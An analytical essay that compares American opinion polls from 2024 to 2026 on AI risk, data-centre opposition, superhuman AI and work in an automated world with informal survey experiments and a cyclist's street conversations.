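If people's opinions about AI are firm, a stranger's argument should not change them much. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal surveys that the research group ran in 2024 with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. People first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humans. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

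In the first round, AI Impacts put counterarguments under each argument for AI risk. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, and many of those who lowered it still called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then removed the counterarguments, and the average change turned positive. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

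The reversal is suggestive, but it rests mostly on those 40 people. If moves up and down were equally likely, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur only about 1% of the time, so the downward shift in that round was probably real. But AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw counterarguments, so something else may have differed between the rounds. The upward shift in the main round is less certain. About 100 people raised their estimates and about 75 lowered them, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

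Many of the changes may not reflect changes of mind. People who entered their estimates with a slider moved more in both directions, presumably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. People who chose from buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem normal. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It did worse than most at raising people's estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

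Before reading anything, people put the chance of disaster at 24% on average, with a median of 11%. A reader of the results doubted that the typical person really believed this, since the world would look quite different if they did. The experiment suggests that in 2024 most people did not have a settled number in mind, and that the form they filled in could affect their answers about as much as an argument could. This is unsurprising, because few people have ever had a reason to put a probability on human extinction. Their wish for caution may still have been firm, since someone who can't say whether the risk is 2% or 20% may be quite sure that either is too high.

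The same reader suggested following each counterargument with a response. Soares did something close to this at the Harvard event when he answered Kestin's counterarguments, and far more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Perhaps people lean towards whichever side they heard last. But the Harvard audience had come to hear Soares and listened for an hour instead of reading a paragraph, so this is only a guess. Randomly varying the order of arguments and counterarguments would test it.

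At Harvard, people who already knew the arguments well changed their estimates the least. If that holds elsewhere, the public's estimates should become firmer as more people hear both sides, but they could settle higher or lower than they are today.

### What people do about it

Americans now worry more about AI and use it more. Forty-nine percent use chatbots at least occasionally, and 73% are concerned about human survival. If both figures describe the same public, at least 22% of adults (73 + 49 − 100) must be both users and concerned, and the true share is probably much higher.

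Rising use of AI is weak evidence of whether people who tell pollsters they are concerned about it mean what they say. One person who gives up chatbots loses a useful tool and makes almost no difference to how companies develop AI. Some people have to use AI at work. Worry can even be a reason to use it, because a worker who fears being replaced has good reason to learn how the technology works. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

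Actions that require some sacrifice and could change the outcome are a better test. Data centres are the part of AI that people can most easily act against, because local officials often have to approve them. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 72% were opposed and 21% were in favour.

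Strong opposition does not always make something a voting issue. EconoTimes reports that 30% of registered voters told Gallup in October that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. If registered voters are about as opposed as other adults, more than a third of strong opponents did not rate the issue that highly, even if everyone who did was a strong opponent. Still, 30% is far more than the 1% who call technology the country's most important problem, though less than the 47% who said the situation in Iran was extremely important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists Iran with the economy and health care as voters' leading priorities.

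On election day in November, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Only about three in ten chose any other issue, so AI can't have been the top issue for many. But a congressional election is a poor test of how much people care about AI. A voter has to choose a candidate's whole platform, and the parties may offer no clear choice on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who considers AI the greatest danger in the world could still vote on health care if the candidates differed on health care but not on AI.

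A referendum on a single data centre would avoid this problem, because people would be voting only on the project. It would also show how months of argument about noise, electricity bills and tax revenue affect opposition. The result could differ from a poll's even if everyone had answered the pollster sincerely, because the people who care most are the most likely to vote. That makes a referendum more useful for predicting what a town will do, though a poll may be a better guide to what its residents think.

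### Is answering a survey a way of taking part?

Governments and AI companies increasingly use surveys to show that they have consulted the public. In *Surveys Considered Harmful* (2024), Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues warn that surveys can become a substitute for giving people any influence. They draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which puts attitude surveys on the fourth of its eight rungs, consultation. People state their views, but someone else chooses the questions, interprets the answers and decides what to do. Arnstein favoured committees and partnerships, in which citizens help make the decisions.

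Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that included surveys of the public about AI. In 38 of them, the researchers had not asked participants for feedback while designing the survey, and 11 had no authors from the countries they studied. Fourteen claimed to have representative samples, but they used the word "representative" inconsistently. Such studies can misjudge minorities badly even when they describe the majority well. Tahaei and colleagues cite two British health surveys. One found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and the other found 6%, but the results for people who identified as European did not differ in this way.

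Their objection is strongest when a pollster's choice of subject determines what the public can ask for. If a company surveys people about which safety rules they prefer, nobody can answer that they would rather not have the product. Open-ended questions help a little because people can raise matters the pollster had not considered, but the company still decides whether to act on the answers.

Committees and public meetings tend to attract only people who care a lot and have the time, a weakness that good surveys don't share. The political scientist Sidney Verba argued in 1996 that surveys come close to the democratic ideal of giving everyone an equal voice, because interviewers seek out people who would never write to a politician or speak at a meeting. This matters particularly for AI, because a large majority is concerned about it but very few people raise the subject unasked. If a government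 listened only to those who came forward, it would hear mostly from AI companies, campaigners and the neighbours of data centres. It could instead survey a random sample to find out how many people share a concern, then invite some of them, also chosen at random, to help decide what to do about it.

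## Street impressions checked against national polls

The cyclist's conclusions about the American public, drawn from conversations around June 2026, are specific enough to compare with national polls. According to the cyclist, almost nobody outside the industry knows what current AI can do, almost everyone is concerned about AI or becomes so after a little thought, and most people think human-level AI exists or is near. The cyclist also concluded that complaints about water and the environment stand in for a deeper fear of change, and that a comfortable world in which nobody is needed upsets people more than extinction does.

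Gao's polls of the American public, reported in *My hobby*, cover several of the same subjects, but nobody else can check them. The pollster's terms of service don't let Gao name it when publishing results, and Gao gives no sample sizes. The respondents were paid internet users, with responses weighted to match the census. A gap of a few points between one of these polls and another source therefore means little.

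### What people know about current AI

The cyclist reported that people in "Normal America" had no paid AI account, didn't know what Claude Code was (Anthropic's AI tool for writing software) and had no idea how capable recent models were. Figures on spending and use support the first two points. *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use, though this excludes accounts that employers pay for. In early March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 2,021 members of its random panel which AI services they had used in the past week. 31% had used ChatGPT, 21% Google's Gemini and only 3% Claude. Epoch AI, the research group that ran the survey with Ipsos, found 4.4% for Claude later that month. Few people can therefore have used Claude Code, though more may have heard of it.

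It is harder to say whether people have "any idea" what AI can do. About a quarter of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots every day, and 45% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they know a great deal or a good amount about AI. Some of them may overrate their knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 adults in July 2026 to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but the average score was 48%. Among daily users, 82% said this, and their average score was 49%. Guessing would give 50% if everyone had to choose an answer. However, the sample was not random, and careless respondents would have lowered the average.

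People did better in the Future of Life Institute's national poll, reported in full in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Respondents said when they thought AI would be able to do each of 16 things, some of which it could already do. About a quarter got at least 12 right, and 15% got fewer than eight. Most recognised that AI can translate and recommend films, but just under half judged correctly whether it can deceive people.

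The cyclist was therefore right about the products but too sweeping about people's understanding. The cyclist's view differs from the poll results partly because the cyclist expected people to know how cheaply AI can now write software, which none of these polls tested.

### Concern before and after a little thought

Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans are very or somewhat concerned about AI, which is close to the cyclist's "almost everyone", but fewer than half of those people are very concerned. Strong concern varies by party. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Majorities of both parties, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, held the milder view that AI is developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing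 too fast*, 2026).

The second half of the claim, that unconcerned people become concerned once they think about it, is harder to test. One approach is to compare people who know different amounts about AI, as the Quinnipiac University Poll did in March 2026.

| How much people said they knew about AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 29% | 79% |
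| A good amount | 39% | 44% | 83% |
| Just some | 35% | 48% | 83% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 39% | 70% |

If people in the last row came to resemble those in the other rows as they learned more, perhaps one in ten of them would become concerned. The rows differ more in how strongly people worry, which fits the New York canvasser's impression that the people who knew most about AI worried most. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it, so the table doesn't show that learning causes concern.

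*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an experiment that avoids this problem. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible harms, from deepfakes to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 4. A random half read only a one-sentence definition of each harm, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points, which could easily be chance. But even a one-sentence definition makes people think, so both groups had already done some of the thinking the cyclist had in mind. A better test would compare them with people who had read nothing.

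The Annenberg Public Policy Center questioned the same people twice. In February and March 2026, they answered 14 questions about AI. Four months later, the share who expected AI to harm the country had, if anything, fallen slightly, from 42% to 39%. If a little thought makes people concerned, the effect apparently doesn't last or is too small to notice when so many are already concerned.

The clash probably arises because the cyclist led people through a series of steps before asking for their opinion. Similarly, the newcomers at the Harvard event, who heard an hour of argument, changed their views much more than the people who read about the 16 harms. So the cyclist may be right that people become concerned after hearing a particular argument, but "a little thought" is a poor description of that argument.

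### Whether human-level AI exists or is near

Most people the cyclist talked to thought AI had reached human level or was very close, and were willing to accept that superhuman AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. When Gao described superhuman AI to Americans in mid-2025, only 25% thought it would ever be possible. In a rerun about half a year later, 35% did.

Human-level AI is easier to believe in than superhuman AI, so Gao's polls don't directly contradict the first part of the claim. Gallup's polling addresses that part more directly. In 2026, as in 2023, Americans thought AI performed worse than people on every task Gallup asked about, including driving a car and giving medical advice. Their opinion of AI had improved, but mainly because more of them now considered it comparable to people. The share who thought it drove worse fell by seven points.

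The difference may be partly due to whom people compare AI with. Someone who thinks a chatbot knows more medicine than they do but less than a doctor would agree with the cyclist that AI is smarter than they are, and would also tell Gallup that it gives worse medical advice than people. FavTutor, a tutoring website, describes an Elon University survey in which 49% of people who used language models thought the models were smarter than they were. Since 52% of adults used them, that is only about a quarter of all adults (0.52 × 0.49), though the share would be higher if many non-users agreed.

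The second part of the claim does conflict with Gao's results, but so does a Future of Life Institute poll in which 49% of Americans expected superhuman AI within five years. Bryson Gillette, which conducted the poll, also reports that 67% thought companies would eventually develop it, while 23% thought something would prevent them. People who expect superhuman AI must also consider it possible, if their views are consistent.

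The institute ran its poll in September and October 2025, between Gao's two polls, so changing opinion can't explain this disagreement. The definitions don't explain it either, since both described AI that is better than humans. But the institute first told respondents that several companies intended to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers thought it could follow human-expert AI within months or even weeks. It then asked them to choose a date from a list that began with "already exists", while Gao asked whether such AI was possible at all. Gao also reports only the share who thought it was possible, and some of the rest may have been unsure.

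The institute and the cyclist both introduced the idea to people before asking about it, and both found that many people believed it. But few of the institute's respondents accepted the part about a rapid transition, so they weren't just repeating what they had read. That result also conflicts with the cyclist's impression that people readily believe AI will improve itself.

The later date of the street interviews may also explain some of the difference. If belief had kept rising at the pace Gao measured, it would have reached about 45% by mid-2026, still a minority. The cyclist spent his last ten days talking with company founders in Berkeley, which would have raised the apparent share further. Overall, the claim describes what people will go along with, and Gao's figures are a better guide to what they already believed.

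### Water as a stand-in for something else

According to the cyclist, people often brought up AI's water use but dropped the subject when told it wasn't a huge concern. The cyclist inferred that they were really afraid of change. Environmental impact did rank fairly low among worries in Gao's poll, though that doesn't mean the worry was insincere. In the poll, 38% were worried about it, compared with 56% about jobs and wages and 57% about losing control of AI.

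The study by Travis M. gives some support to the idea of a deeper fear. People who were more concerned about one harm were usually more concerned about the others too. The average correlation between concern about one harm and concern about another was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A general unease about AI would produce this pattern, but so would a habit of choosing high or low numbers, because people used the same scale 16 times. The list of harms left out water and the environment, so the study can't show whether concern about them follows the same pattern.

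The Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures let us separate opposition to data centres from opinion of AI. In June and July 2026, people who used AI a lot were much less pessimistic than other people about its effect on the country, but almost as opposed to a data centre nearby.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose new data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|
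| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Something about the data centre buildings themselves seems to bother people. Heavy AI users were not much less opposed to them, as they should have been if opposition were mainly a way of expressing fear of AI. Opposition also rose by 12 points in the four months before this survey, while the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise.

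Expectations of environmental harm also follow familiar divisions over the environment. Annenberg found that 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, a gap of 21 points, compared with nine points on privacy. The gap between people under 30 and those over 64 was 32 points on the environment and eight on privacy. A general fear of change would not explain why people are so much more divided over the environment than over privacy.

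In a Quinnipiac University poll, 64% of people who opposed a data centre in their community chose water use as a reason. That is about 42% of all adults (0.65 × 0.64). However, the only other reasons on the list were electricity costs and noise, so people who opposed the building because they disliked AI couldn't say so. Some of them may have picked water instead, but Annenberg's results make it unlikely that most people who cite water do so for this reason.

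### Comfort without being needed

The cyclist asked people to imagine that machines did everything and a good welfare system took care of everyone. People could still work if they liked, but their work would make no difference to anybody else. Most reacted strongly against this world. When the cyclist asked whether AI might go rogue and kill everyone, they typically replied, without much emotion, that it sounded possible.

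A poll of 3,008 registered voters supports the second observation. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% thought extinction likely and did not rank AI that highly, only about 2% thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction (2/27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4/73). These figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on people's priorities.

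Gao's polls come closest to national polls. In *My hobby*, Gao writes that the first result was so surprising that it led to two more versions of the poll.

| World described | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works on whatever they want, as much as they want, and lives well, while robots do the rest | 51% | 25% |
| The same comfort comes from magic and takes nothing from anyone | 38% | 34% |
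| Everyone earns ten times as much, after inflation | 39% | 19% |

Gao had suspected that the robots reminded people of job losses, but removing them didn't raise support. The third version didn't mention giving up work, yet it was no more popular than the second. So some people's resistance may have little to do with being needed. They may distrust any offer that sounds too good, or think that great wealth would spoil people. One reader suggested that people expect morals to decay if nobody has to do anything unpleasant.

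Half of Gao's respondents liked the first world, while most of the cyclist's respondents disliked a similar one. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Gao described freedom to choose one's work, whereas the cyclist stressed that the work would be useless to everyone else. A retired teacher might love the idea of painting all day but hate the thought that no pupil would ever need her again. The cyclist's version is also closer to the loss of human abilities and connections that Pew's respondents named most often.

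The Future of Life Institute's poll covered abundance and extinction separately. Bryson Gillette reports that 66% considered abundance a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop it. Some of them presumably thought extinction too unlikely to matter, while others may have meant that it would be bad. These results don't show which outcome people would rather avoid.

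People can also be upset by a description of something they would still choose over the alternative. They can picture a useless afternoon, but few can picture the end of humanity, so the afternoon may provoke a stronger reaction even in someone who would choose it without hesitation. The cyclist's observation is credible as a report of how people reacted, but it doesn't show that Americans consider comfort without purpose worse than death.

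### Who wants superhuman AI built

When the New York canvasser asked about superhuman AI, two of the 96 people with an opinion wanted development to go ahead under current regulations or as fast as possible. In Gao's national poll, 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one.

The Future of Life Institute's poll found more support. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and a further 34% wanted confirmation first that it could be controlled and made safe. (The institute funds the publisher of Transformer, an AI news site.) Bryson Gillette classed 16% as "bought in", meaning they wanted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Another 16% were ambiguous.

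The surveys each found that few people want superhuman AI built soon, but the difference between 2% and 16% is too large to be due to chance. Among people who gave the institute an opinion, about one in six supported development. A random sample of 96 from that population would include two or fewer supporters only about once in 200,000 tries.

What people learned before answering may explain some of the gap. The institute's respondents had rated possible benefits, such as ending disease, as well as risks, while the New Yorkers had heard one sentence about machines far smarter than humans. The canvasser first asked whether anyone should develop such AI, but that doesn't explain the gap, because supporters would have said yes and then heard the more detailed options.

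The people surveyed also differed. Supporters in the institute's poll were disproportionately young, male and employed in technology, and the canvasser may have met few such people in parks and at front doors. Some of the poll's supporters may instead have been careless respondents. Support was 23% among people who scored worst on the test of what AI can do. That group was younger and more often Hispanic than the rest, and bogus respondents tend to claim to be young and Hispanic. But the group made up only 15% of the sample, and support would still be about 14% without it. The canvasser's result is therefore probably too low for the country as a whole.

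The Future of Life Institute also made support for superhuman AI look smaller than its own data show. It emphasised that only 5% wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and its president, Max Tegmark, restated this in an announcement as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% includes people who were unsure and about 11% who were content with normal business development. AI companies are already racing one another, so some of that 11% may not have objected to a race.

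### Questions the pollsters left out

None of these polls asked how people would feel if nobody needed them. A pollster could describe Gao's first world to everyone in a sample, and also tell a random half that their work would make no difference to anyone. The difference in support between the two halves would show how much being needed matters. The pollster could then ask everyone to choose between that world and a stated chance of extinction, whereas the cyclist could only infer people's preference from their reactions.

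Pollsters could also test the complaints about water that came up in the conversations. They could tell half of the people who object to a data centre's water use that it will recycle its water, then ask everyone again whether they oppose it and why. If water is the real objection, opposition should fall among those who were told. If they still oppose the data centre but give a different reason, the cyclist's explanation would look much stronger.

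In New York, some people feared AI but opposed treaties to limit it because they didn't trust other countries to comply. One man said it would make no difference if 99% of people wanted no more AI, since rogue actors would build it anyway. The polls asked whether people wanted limits, but not whether they thought limits would work. Without that question, a pollster can't tell someone who wants AI to advance from someone who would like to stop it but thinks that's impossible.
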